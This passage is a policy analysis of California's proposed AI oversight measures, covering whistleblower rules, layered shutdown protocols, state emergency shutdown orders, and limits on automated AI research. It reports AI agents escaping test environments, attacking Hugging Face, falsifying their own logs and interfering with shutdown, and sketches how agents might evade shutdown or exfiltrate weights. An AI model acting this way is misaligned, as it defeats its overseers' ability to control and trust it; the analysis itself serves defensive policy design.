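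The protection is strong for those who qualify. An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large frontier developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

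GovOps would extend the protection to contractors and former employees. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) shows that the July 2025 version of SB 53 protected contractors, but lawmakers had removed that protection by September. Developers use contractors for some of the work most likely to reveal a danger, such as testing whether a model will help with a weapon, and they can often end a contract with little notice. Lawmakers should also say whether the staff of an IVO count as contractors, since they would see more of a developer than almost any other outsider.

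A company can't fire a former employee, but it can still sue them or threaten to take back their shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

The extension would leave other gaps. An engineer who works on a product instead of on safety might discover a catastrophic risk but fall outside SB 53's definition of a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* criticises the limit to catastrophic risk, which excludes harms such as biased hiring and damage to children's mental health. Those harms matter, but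 they fit better in a broader whistleblower law than in one about frontier models.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

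The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can welcome an outside evaluation and still have a legitimate rule about which documents its staff may share, but it can also use such a rule as a pretext to get rid of critics. The public evidence does not show which happened here.

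GovOps's extension would not have helped the researchers keep their jobs. They were employees when they spoke to METR, and their safety work probably meant SB 53 already covered them. But SB 53 protects disclosures only to certain recipients, and METR, a private nonprofit, is not one of them. The law would not have protected the conversation even if they had told METR about a catastrophic risk. If they had taken the same information to the attorney general and OpenAI had fired them for it, the company would have had to prove its reasons to a high standard in court.

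Now that they have left, the extension could help them by protecting any later report they make to the attorney general. To protect the next researcher in Korbak's position, lawmakers would need to add licensed IVOs to the list of recipients. Engineers will be much less candid with on-site auditors if they can be fired for an honest answer. The law could still protect developers' trade secrets by requiring the auditors to keep what they hear confidential and share it only with the state.

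## What companies would have to be able to switch off

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their frameworks how they respond to critical safety incidents, but the response doesn't have to include shutting anything down. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) kept the ongoing checks by an independent verification organization (IVO) that the governor had asked about in the September executive order, but it replaced the "kill switch" with a risk containment protocol. Newsweek reported that the protocol has several layers of intervention instead of a simple on-off switch.

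### Why GovOps dropped the single switch

The developer of a frontier model loads copies of its weights, which are a set of files, onto thousands of chips, often in several data centres. Some copies serve the public, some serve the company's own staff, and others run agents on tasks that may take days. A newer version may also be in training. A single switch would have to stop all the copies and the training run at once.

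People would hesitate to use a switch that turns off an entire product. Suppose an engineer notices a few agents behaving strangely and thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the problem is serious. Turning off a product with millions of customers could end the engineer's career, so the engineer will probably wait for more evidence. An engineer who could stop just those agents would have less reason to wait, because a false alarm would waste only a few hours of work.

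With several levels of shutdown, someone under pressure has to choose between them and may choose one that is too narrow. A company can reduce this risk by deciding on the first step in advance. For a problem inside the company, it makes sense to stop everything that uses the suspect model and then restore whatever proves unaffected, because customers lose nothing.

American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens also plan containment in layers. The Division of Regulatory Science and Compliance's *Incident Response Plan* lists primary, secondary and facility containment, which roughly means the sealed cabinet, the room and the building. A germ that escapes the cabinet is still inside the room. The levels for AI don't all nest this way, because a company can withdraw a model from the public while its staff and agents keep using it internally.

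### The four levels

Computing power is the broadest level. A data centre's operator, either the developer or a cloud company, can cut off the chips that are training or running a model. Everything on those chips stops, but copies in other data centres keep running. Pausing a training run loses little work, because developers regularly save the unfinished model and can resume from the last saved version. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a day's pause wastes $4.8 million, which a company with billions in revenue can afford. Cutting off chips that serve customers is far more disruptive, especially if other services share them.

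An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down resources used to train advanced models, according to the California Assembly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that critics objected to the shutdown requirement and to making cloud companies check their customers' identities. Two years after the bill, Microsoft, one of the largest cloud companies, proposed versions of both requirements in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

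The next level is agents that are already running. An agent is a model connected to an ordinary program that sends the model a task, carries out its answers using tools such as a web browser, and sends back the results. Engineers can stop an agent by ending the program or by blocking its requests to the model, which continues to answer everyone else. The user loses the task in progress, and someone has to check for half-finished work, such as a payment that the agent sent but did not record. If the agent has started copies of its program on other machines, blocking requests is more reliable because the copies cannot continue without a model. A resourceful agent might still switch to another company's model.

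Internal access lets a company's employees and automated systems use its models, including unreleased ones. The company's security staff can withdraw this access from everyone or from a single department. Withdrawing it slows research, but public products keep running.

Withdrawing a public deployment stops a model from answering in the developer's app and through its API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Cloud companies that sell the model have to block it too. Training and internal use continue. If the developer can redirect customers to an older model, most of them get somewhat worse answers. Otherwise, every product that relies on the model stops working.

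GovOps's approach also allows narrower steps, such as revoking an agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems) or restricting particular accounts. If one customer is using a model to attack a water company, closing that account affects nobody else, although the attacker may open a new one. Revoking credentials works best when a company knows which agent holds which key. Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. If 700 agents share a key, revoking it to stop one interrupts them all, and the company's records may not show which one misbehaved.

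### Testing and certification

Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Under the proposal from California's Government Operations Agency, each company would test its shutdown protocol, an independent verification organization would verify it, and a senior company official would certify it.

The certificate adds accountability because it gives a powerful person a reason to ask difficult questions before signing. Similarly, American law has since 2002 required chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. California's lawmakers would need to decide the penalty for a false shutdown certificate. But an executive who signs one relies on what staff have reported, so the evidence that a shutdown would work has to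 come from the tests.

Parag Amin, a lawyer, told Newsweek that requiring a kill switch is "no different than businesses being required to have fire extinguishers". The comparison is a reasonable defense of the requirement, but it makes inspection sound too easy. An inspector can check a fire extinguisher in a minute because it is a standard product, while each developer's shutdown system is different and can stop working whenever engineers change the software around it. The checks therefore have to be ongoing, since a successful test in January is weak evidence that the system will work in June.

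Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a trade blog, advises companies to document how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks. It recommends a discussion exercise followed by a live drill where feasible, with a record of any failures. This is sensible, but a company could do it all at a convenient hour with its best engineers waiting. A convincing drill would be harder:

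- The IVO picks the time without warning, and whoever is on duty has to respond.
- It starts with an ambiguous sign of trouble, such as an unexplained login, so that it also measures how long people take to notice and decide.
- Test agents try to keep working by restarting their programs or using spare credentials.
- Any cloud company that hosts the model takes part.
- The IVO confirms from network traffic and the chips' power use that the activity has stopped, because agents can falsify their own logs, as OpenAI's did.
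- The company shows what it would check before turning the system back on.

Shutdown speed matters because agents work quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 147 actions an hour, so a shutdown that took four hours would have allowed almost 600 more. But OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only after the attack had ended, so even an instant shutdown would have come too late. The longest delay in that case was in noticing the attack, and a drill that measures only the time between the order and the shutdown would miss it.

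The controls also have to be out of the model's reach. OpenAI wrote after the attack that highly capable agents can now "work around technical controls", and in experiments some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. For high-consequence systems, Microsoft proposes an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorized activity. Isolating an agent can help investigators see what it has done, since ending its program may erase evidence from the machine's memory.

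A full live drill on a public product would cause the disruption customers fear. A company could instead withdraw the model from 1% of users or from one region, which would test the mechanism but not whether it works everywhere at once. Internal systems are easier to test because a company can shut them down completely for an hour without affecting the public.

### A model that misbehaves before release

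In a November press release, the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing environments. The following case is invented but shares features with those incidents.

A developer's public app runs on an older model, while 300 agents inside the company run on a new model that is still months from release. At 2 a.m. a monitoring system reports that 40 of these agents have created unauthorised credentials and are copying files to an outside storage account.

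| Possible step | What it does | Does the company need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials and block the storage account | Stops the known copying | Yes, within minutes |
| Stop running agents | Ends the work of all 300, since nobody knows yet whether the other 260 are involved | Yes |
| Suspend internal access | Prevents staff and automated systems from starting new agents on the model | Yes, until investigators understand the cause |
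| Cut off computing power | Stops every program in the affected cluster | Only if agents may still control the machines |
| Withdraw the public product | Takes the older model away from customers | No |

The first three steps are probably enough. Revoking credentials alone would be risky, because the agents may have created other credentials that the monitoring system missed. Cutting off computing power is necessary if the agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal system, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. The company can no longer trust commands that pass through that system, so it is safer to disconnect the machines.

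Withdrawing the public app would not stop the 40 agents, because they run on a different model, which they reach through the company's internal systems. Millions of people would also lose a service that had nothing to do with the problem. A law that defined shutdown only as withdrawal from the market would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI did not intend to release one of the two models involved.

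Restarting needs as much care as shutting down. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet a day after the company resumed its tests. A containment protocol could require someone outside the testing team to approve a restart, after confirming that engineers have found the cause and that the new protections stop the same behavior. AB 1 would add an earlier check by requiring developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

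### Copies that nobody can recall

None of the four levels works on open weights that people have already downloaded. No shutdown protocol, including GovOps's, could solve this. Developers can contain an open-weight model only before they release it, so its pre-release tests have to be stricter than those for a model they can withdraw.

Stolen weights present the same problem, except that the developer can try to prevent the theft. Consider a model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to copy them depends on the speed of the connection:

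- at 1 gigabit per second, 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes
- at 10 megabits per second, 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days

A company that limits how fast data can leave the servers holding its weights gains days to notice a theft and cut the connection. The limit has to apply to all the thief's connections combined, and compressing the weights would shorten the time. Once the copying has finished, a shutdown stops only the developer's copy, whether a thief took the weights or the model copied them to an outside server itself.

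Models hosted by cloud partners are a more manageable problem. Anthropic offers Claude both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer may have no direct control over a partner's servers, so its contracts would have to require the partner to act on a shutdown request at any hour. The partner may also be unable to tell what a customer is running on rented chips. Microsoft says cloud companies, developers and the businesses using AI each see different risks and control different safeguards.

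GovOps also gives internet and power companies a role in containment. They can cut off a data centre from outside, which would help if its operator refused to act or had lost control of its own systems. Cutting grid power may not stop the chips, because large data centres usually have batteries and enough generator fuel for a day or more. Cutting the internet connection takes effect sooner and prevents agents from attacking anyone outside, though programs inside the building keep running. Either method would also cut off every other customer in the data centre. Both are useful as a last resort against a model in a known building, but they do little about a stolen copy whose location nobody knows.

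### Hospitals, utilities and other dependent services

A shutdown can harm people who had no part in the incident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing hospitals to postpone operations and airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Similarly, if a frontier model were shut down, a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages from patients would need staff to take over immediately, and an electricity company might lose the agent that schedules its repair crews.

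Having several levels of shutdown reduces this problem. If the danger comes from agents, a developer can stop them and leave the model answering questions, so the hospital keeps its message system even if the electricity company loses its scheduler. But if the model itself is dangerous, for instance because it has begun giving subtly harmful medical advice, the hospital needs it to stop. A blanket exemption for essential services would leave the model running where it could do the most harm.

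Redirecting customers to an older model is usually the best alternative, as long as the older model doesn't have the same fault. Developers would need to keep that model ready and test it at full load, which costs money because the chips reserved for it can't do other work. Switching to a competitor is less dependable. If a developer with half the market shut down, its competitors would have to double their capacity almost at once to serve everyone.

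Microsoft calls on governments to establish continuity and recovery plans for severe incidents, and Bureau of AI advises businesses that use another company's model to work out what would happen if the state ordered a shutdown. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when building their shutdown capability. A similar duty would fit well in the containment protocol, but developers can't meet it alone. A hospital often buys its software from a supplier that uses a frontier model through a cloud company, so the developer may not know that the hospital depends on the model. The hospital would have to ask its suppliers which models they use and practise working without those models.

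## The state's power to order a shutdown

A containment protocol lets a developer stop its own model, but the developer decides whether to use it. GovOps wants the state to be able to make that decision in an emergency, which no California official can do today. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties after a violation. To stop a model, the state would have to persuade a judge to order it, as Bonta is trying to do with OpenAI's testing practices.

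### When officials could act

GovOps proposes two conditions for an emergency shutdown order, according to quotations from its report. Officials would need a "credible reason" to believe there was an imminent threat of catastrophic risk or of a major loss of control. The company would also have to be unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The order would take effect at once and stay in force until a court ruled on it.

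Courts have interpreted "probable cause" for centuries, but "credible reason" is not a standard legal test. It presumably sets a low bar, because officials might have to act on a few log entries and a phone call from someone who is worried. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a kind of risk, so "imminent threat of catastrophic risk", read literally, would let officials act on the threat of a risk. Lawmakers could fix this by referring to catastrophic harm. They would also need to define a "major" loss of control, since OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

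The second condition greatly narrows the power. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI linked its models to the break-in only after the break-in was over, and it began containment the same day. The closest the company came to refusing was resuming its tests on 7 July, after adding protections. Officials would probably never have had grounds for an emergency order.

CalMatters describes the shutdown power as applying when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. It is therefore meant for a company that knows of a danger but disagrees with the state about how serious it is. A developer that earns most of its revenue from one model has an obvious reason to find the evidence against that model ambiguous. It could also avoid refusing outright by saying it is still investigating, so the law would need a deadline after which silence or half-measures count as refusal.

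Ordering a company to shut down its model achieves nothing if the company can't do it. The order would have to reach somebody who can, such as the cloud company that hosts the model or the internet provider that connects the data centre. Lawmakers should say explicitly that shutdown orders bind these companies, because a cloud company won't cut off one of its largest customers if it doubts that the order is legally binding.

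The penalty for ignoring the order also needs to be much larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order from the secretary of homeland security, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

That bill names an official, whereas the California governor's press release gives the shutdown power to "the state", and the published quotations from the GovOps report do not identify who would decide.

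### Corrective-action orders

GovOps recommends a slower procedure for breaches that are not emergencies. A corrective-action order would require a company to fix a problem, such as a failure to meet a security standard, and the company could contest the order in court before it took effect.

The table shows one order of each kind, from the first evidence to a court ruling. Both cases and their times are invented, and lawmakers would have to set the actual times.

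| Stage | Emergency shutdown order | Corrective-action order |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Friday, 2 p.m.: an on-site auditor sees agents breaking into a water company's control system | Day 1: an auditor finds that 900 employees can copy the model's weights, although the state's limit is 50 |
| The company's chance to act | 3 p.m.: officials ask the company to stop every agent on the model, and it stops only the 12 it has identified | Day 10: the company receives the finding and argues that the limit is unreasonable |
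| The state's order | 5 p.m.: suspend the model | Day 30: reduce access within 60 days |
| Immediate effect | The model goes offline that evening | None, because the company goes to court on day 45 |
| Court hearing | Tuesday: a judge hears both sides while the model stays off | Day 150: a judge hears both sides while 900 employees keep their access |
| Ruling | Wednesday: the model may run again, but without agents | Day 200: the judge upholds the order, and the 60 days begin |

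If an emergency order is a mistake, the company and its customers lose the model for five days before a judge decides. When a company contests a corrective-action order, the public bears the risk for 260 days. That delay would give a company with good lawyers a reason to contest every such order, even when it expected to lose. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by counting penalties from the original deadline if the company loses, or by letting a judge require temporary precautions, such as a log of everyone who copies the weights.

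The difference in speed between the two procedures could also tempt officials to exaggerate. Suppose a developer will finish training a worrying model in six weeks. The danger is not imminent, but a corrective-action order might take six months. An official who sincerely feared the model would be under pressure to call the threat imminent to use the faster power. A court order that a judge could grant within a week or two would let the official act in time without exaggerating.

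### Going to a judge first

In urgent cases, California judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side. They then normally hold a hearing within 15 days. Because a neutral judge can act that fast, one can reasonably question why the state needs its own shutdown power.

Even a fast court order may be too slow to stop AI agents. Lawyers might need 12 hours to collect evidence, write sworn statements and find a judge on a Friday night. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 147 actions an hour. At that rate, a group of agents could take nearly 1,800 more actions before a judge heard the case. The judge would also need a law to apply, and nobody yet knows whether general laws on nuisance or unfair competition are enough to stop a model.

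The argument for letting officials act without a judge is much weaker for other dangers. If a researcher finds a new way around a released model's safeguards, waiting half a day for a judge probably makes little difference, because the flaw has existed since the release. Lawmakers could let officials act alone only when waiting for a judge would be too dangerous, and give judges clear authority to stop a model in every other case. This would reduce safety only slightly and would keep most shutdown decisions away from politicians.

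### Acting before a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking property "without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. The government must usually give an owner notice and a hearing first, but the Supreme Court has long accepted an exception when waiting would endanger the public.

In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse refused to hand them over, so the city blocked its deliveries. The Court held that a city may seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing, because people might eat it before a hearing took place. The owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been wholesome.

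A lawsuit for damages would be less useful to an AI company. California officials are generally immune from damages for decisions the law leaves to their judgment, so a company might recover nothing after a mistaken shutdown. Lawmakers could offer compensation for orders that a court finds unjustified, but this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and fear of that cost might stop officials from ordering a shutdown when they should.

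*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) involved a power much closer to the one GovOps proposes. A federal law let inspectors order a surface mine to stop work immediately if conditions there put the public in imminent danger. The Court upheld the law, which defined such a danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm before the mine's operator could correct it. An operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The order also expired after 30 days unless the government held a hearing at or near the mine.

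A state that acts before holding a hearing must still offer a prompt one afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not guarantee a prompt hearing after the suspension. California could lose on the same ground, since an order that lasts until a court rules could stay in force for months while the company waits for a hearing date.

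Mistakes are also more likely with AI than with mines. An inspector can see that a slope is about to collapse, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This strengthens the case for a fast hearing, but it doesn't mean the state has to hold one before acting. The judge will need technical help, which could come from the auditors or a court-appointed expert.

California's general law on administrative agencies already contains a suitable procedure for emergency decisions. If practicable, an agency must give the affected party notice and a chance to respond before it acts, and a phone call can be enough. The agency may take only the action necessary to avoid the danger. It must briefly explain its reasons in writing and begin a full proceeding within ten days. If lawmakers applied these rules to shutdown orders and defined the trigger as carefully as the mining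 law did, the power would very probably survive a due process challenge.

### The free speech objection

Millions of people use AI models to write and find information, so an order to shut one down stops a great deal of future expression, nearly all of it harmless. Courts call a government order that prevents speech in advance a prior restraint, and they almost never allow one under the First Amendment.

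Supporters of the power can reply that the order targets conduct. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), a New York prosecutor tried to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The owner argued that the closure violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed because the state was acting against the prostitution, not the books. Similarly, if AI agents are breaking into a power company's network, the state can stop the model that runs them without objecting to anything the model has written.

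The reply is weaker when the danger comes from the model's answers. If a model explains how to make a virus more contagious, the state is objecting to information. A court might still uphold the order, because preventing mass deaths is about as strong a reason as a government can have. But it would ask why the state couldn't require the company to block answers about viruses and leave the rest of the model running.

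American courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. California would be unwise to rely on that ruling. A safer course is to copy the rule that the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. Requiring the state to ask a judge to confirm each shutdown order within a few days would also answer much of the due process objection.

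### Vague triggers and political use

A shutdown power can be constitutional and still be easy to abuse. In October, a month before GovOps published its recommendations, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it was "dangerously unclear" who would use the kill switches lawmakers were proposing, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. GovOps has since explained fairly well what would be shut off, through its levels of containment. But it has said only in general terms when a shutdown would be justified, and hardly anything about who would use the switches.

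Bureau of AI similarly criticizes California's trigger as a standard of judgment instead of a measurement. Whoever holds the power would have to apply that standard under pressure, with whatever evidence was available. Some judgment is unavoidable, because a list of exact triggers would miss any danger its writers had not imagined. The law could still give examples, such as agents attacking essential services or a model copying itself to outside servers, and require stronger evidence for anything else.

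An official could also misuse the power without issuing an order. Suppose a governor's aide calls a company whose chatbot has been giving unflattering answers about the governor, and mentions in passing that the state is worried about the model's safety. The company might change the answers, and no court would review what happened.

Recent events give some basis for the worry that a government may use a security power against an AI company it is in a dispute with. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic, and a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. The case involved a federal department and a law on government purchasing, so it is not evidence about California's officials.

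Several safeguards would make abuse harder:

- **A named decision-maker.** The director of Cal OES is a natural choice because developers' incident reports go there. The director serves at the governor's pleasure, so the law could also require the signature of the attorney general, whom voters elect separately.
- **Written findings.** A single page could set out the evidence, what the company failed to do, and why a narrower step would not work. The company would get it with the order, and the public would get a version without dangerous details.
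- **A time limit.** The order would lapse after perhaps seven days unless a judge extended it.
- **Fast review.** A judge would hear the case within perhaps 72 hours, and the state would have to prove that the order was justified.
- **A record of informal requests.** Officials would log every request to restrict a model and report the log to the Legislature, which would discourage the kind of phone call described above.

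These safeguards would hardly delay a shutdown in a real emergency. Officials need only the signatures and the page of findings before they issue the order, and they could prepare both in an hour while waiting for the company to respond.

They would not help with timid officials, who would feel the same pressure to wait as an engineer deciding whether to turn off a popular product. Requiring the auditors to give a written recommendation would help with both problems, since an official who ignored a warning would have to explain why.

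### The federal shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already forced two leading AI models offline, using a law that Congress wrote for other purposes. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest and most powerful models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

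The dispute had begun about a day earlier. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary. The two sides disagree about what followed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the flaw could help someone get a cyberweapon working and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

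Ten days before the letter, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out. The government had no mandatory review process, so it instead used export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may send abroad. Under those rules, the Commerce Department can notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public or giving its reasons in advance.

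The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two main problems:

- The regulation that the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China. The letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere.
- Export rules can apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But a person who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the model, only its answers, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

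Commerce could answer that foreign rivals can train models on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. *Harvard Law Review* is sceptical, noting that the rules on releasing software to foreigners don't cover the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. It argued that the order exceeded every legal power that might support it, and that the models count as "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions.

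Customers had no warning. Anthropic confirmed that the order took effect immediately. CEPA, a think tank that works on European and American policy, argues that the shutdown was meant to stop attackers but hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. These are a critic's judgments, and nobody has measured how many attacks the order prevented or allowed.

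The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and both models returned the next day. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that one of the changes was that Fable 5 would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

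This was a far narrower measure than the shutdown. If Anthropic had been able to put it in place on 12 June, customers would have had a weaker model for some of their programming and kept everything else. But neither side may have known then that this would be enough. An emergency order can reasonably start broad, as long as officials must review it every few days and narrow it as they learn more.

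The order's effect was also much broader than its wording. Commerce restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic's systems could not restrict access that way, so the company had to either break the order or turn everything off. California could avoid this by ordering steps that a developer has already tested under its containment protocol. An official would then know before signing whether the company could stop agents within an hour, or block one kind of request, without withdrawing the whole model.

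Whether the June case would have met GovOps's conditions depends on whose account is accurate. By Sacks's account, officials could point to a grave threat and a company that refused to act, but Anthropic said there was no imminent threat. Anthropic also said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. A requirement for written findings would have forced the government to describe the flaw, so that the company could fix it or a judge could assess it.

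Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers, proportionate remedies, and protection against capture by industry. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar two days before the letter arrived. He wanted qualified outsiders to conduct mandatory tests of models and the government to be able to block any model the tests showed to be too dangerous, with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic, the company that the shutdown hurt most, therefore supports a power to stop models if the law controls how officials use it.

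### Britain and the European Union

On the day GovOps published its recommendations, a committee of Britain's House of Commons called for the British government to have the power to stop AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's oversight of AI, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation, and the committee warns that this does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. GovOps's emergency order is meant for the same kind of disagreement.

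The British government had rejected the idea two months earlier. It argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarizes a BBC report. The committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies, outside Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models. A British order could stop a hospital in Leeds from relying on a faulty model but not stop agents on American servers from attacking the hospital. The objection is much weaker in California, where the state can order the company that trains the model to shut it down.

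The European Union already has a similar power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, and it can fine a company that does not comply. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Before using them, the Commission may open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic and the Commerce Department went through a similar process informally in June, but only after the models had gone offline.

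The EU's procedure is usually closer to a corrective-action order. A company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. California's lawmakers could put the same duty on whichever official they choose to order shutdowns.

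The EU's power is narrower in that it concerns models on the European market. It would not clearly reach a model that a company is still testing in San Francisco, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

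## A power to cap AI that builds AI

Besides the power to shut down existing models, GovOps wants the state to monitor how developers use their models to build the next ones, and to be able to limit that work if it becomes too dangerous.

### Automated research and self-improvement

Developers improve their models through thousands of experiments. A research team chooses a question, such as why a model makes mistakes in long calculations, then designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it on a cluster of chips and interprets the result. Automated AI research is the part of this work that AI systems do instead of people. Leading laboratories report that agents already write much of their code and support a fast-growing number of experiments, according to *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents judge research ideas.

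In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI model would design a more capable model, which would design a still more capable one, without needing people at any stage. The Governor of California uses the term in this strict sense, for a model that designs its successor "without human input".

OpenAI uses the term RSI more loosely. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, RSI means that "AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and OpenAI sees early signs of it in today's systems. Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

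RSI has begun by OpenAI's definition but does not yet exist by California's. A cap that applied only to RSI as California defines it would not take effect until people had left the process. GovOps's proposed power is more useful because it covers automated AI research, which is how a developer would get to RSI.

### How research could outrun oversight

The worry behind the proposal is a loss of human "visibility into and control of" AI development, in the words of the governor's press release. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

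1. AI systems take over more of the research because they work faster and cost less than people.
2. They help to build a better model, which is also a better researcher, so the next model arrives sooner.
3. People can't read any faster than before. Suppose a company's staff can examine 500 experiments a week and its agents run 500. If the agents become 16 times as productive, they run 8,000, and the staff see about 6% of them.
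4. A flaw in one model can pass to its successors, because each model writes training data for the next one and helps to grade it.
5. AI systems also do more of the testing, and they may share the flaw. People then lose the ability to notice it or correct it.

Anthropic described a similar outcome in a 2026 report on where AI research might lead. It wrote that if models improved themselves with only computing power to limit them, rare cases of misalignment (behavior that departs from the developer's intent) could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them", as quoted by The Decoder. The scenario is hypothetical, though it comes from a company that knows the work well.

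The second step is the easiest to doubt. Research can't go much faster than its slowest part, and a standard formula shows by how much the remaining human work holds it back:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of research time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research becomes only ten times faster, because people still need as long as before for the other 10%. The formula assumes the tasks are done one after another.

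Computing power is another limit. An experiment that needs 10,000 chips for a month still needs them, no matter how quickly an agent writes the code. Good ideas may also become harder to find as developers use up the easy ones. And AI can help with oversight, for instance by picking out the 500 experiments that most need human review.

These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion in capabilities, but they are less reassuring about oversight, which deteriorates whenever research grows faster than people's ability to check it, even if the growth is gradual. By the same formula, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to 100 times if AI does 99% of the work instead of 90%. A company therefore gains most by removing the last few human tasks, which are likely to include deciding what to study and whether to trust the results.

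### Quarterly reports and a standby power

SB 53 does not restrict automated research. The confidential risk summaries that Cal OES receives don't have to include figures on how much research the models do, and the public sees these figures only when a company chooses to release them.

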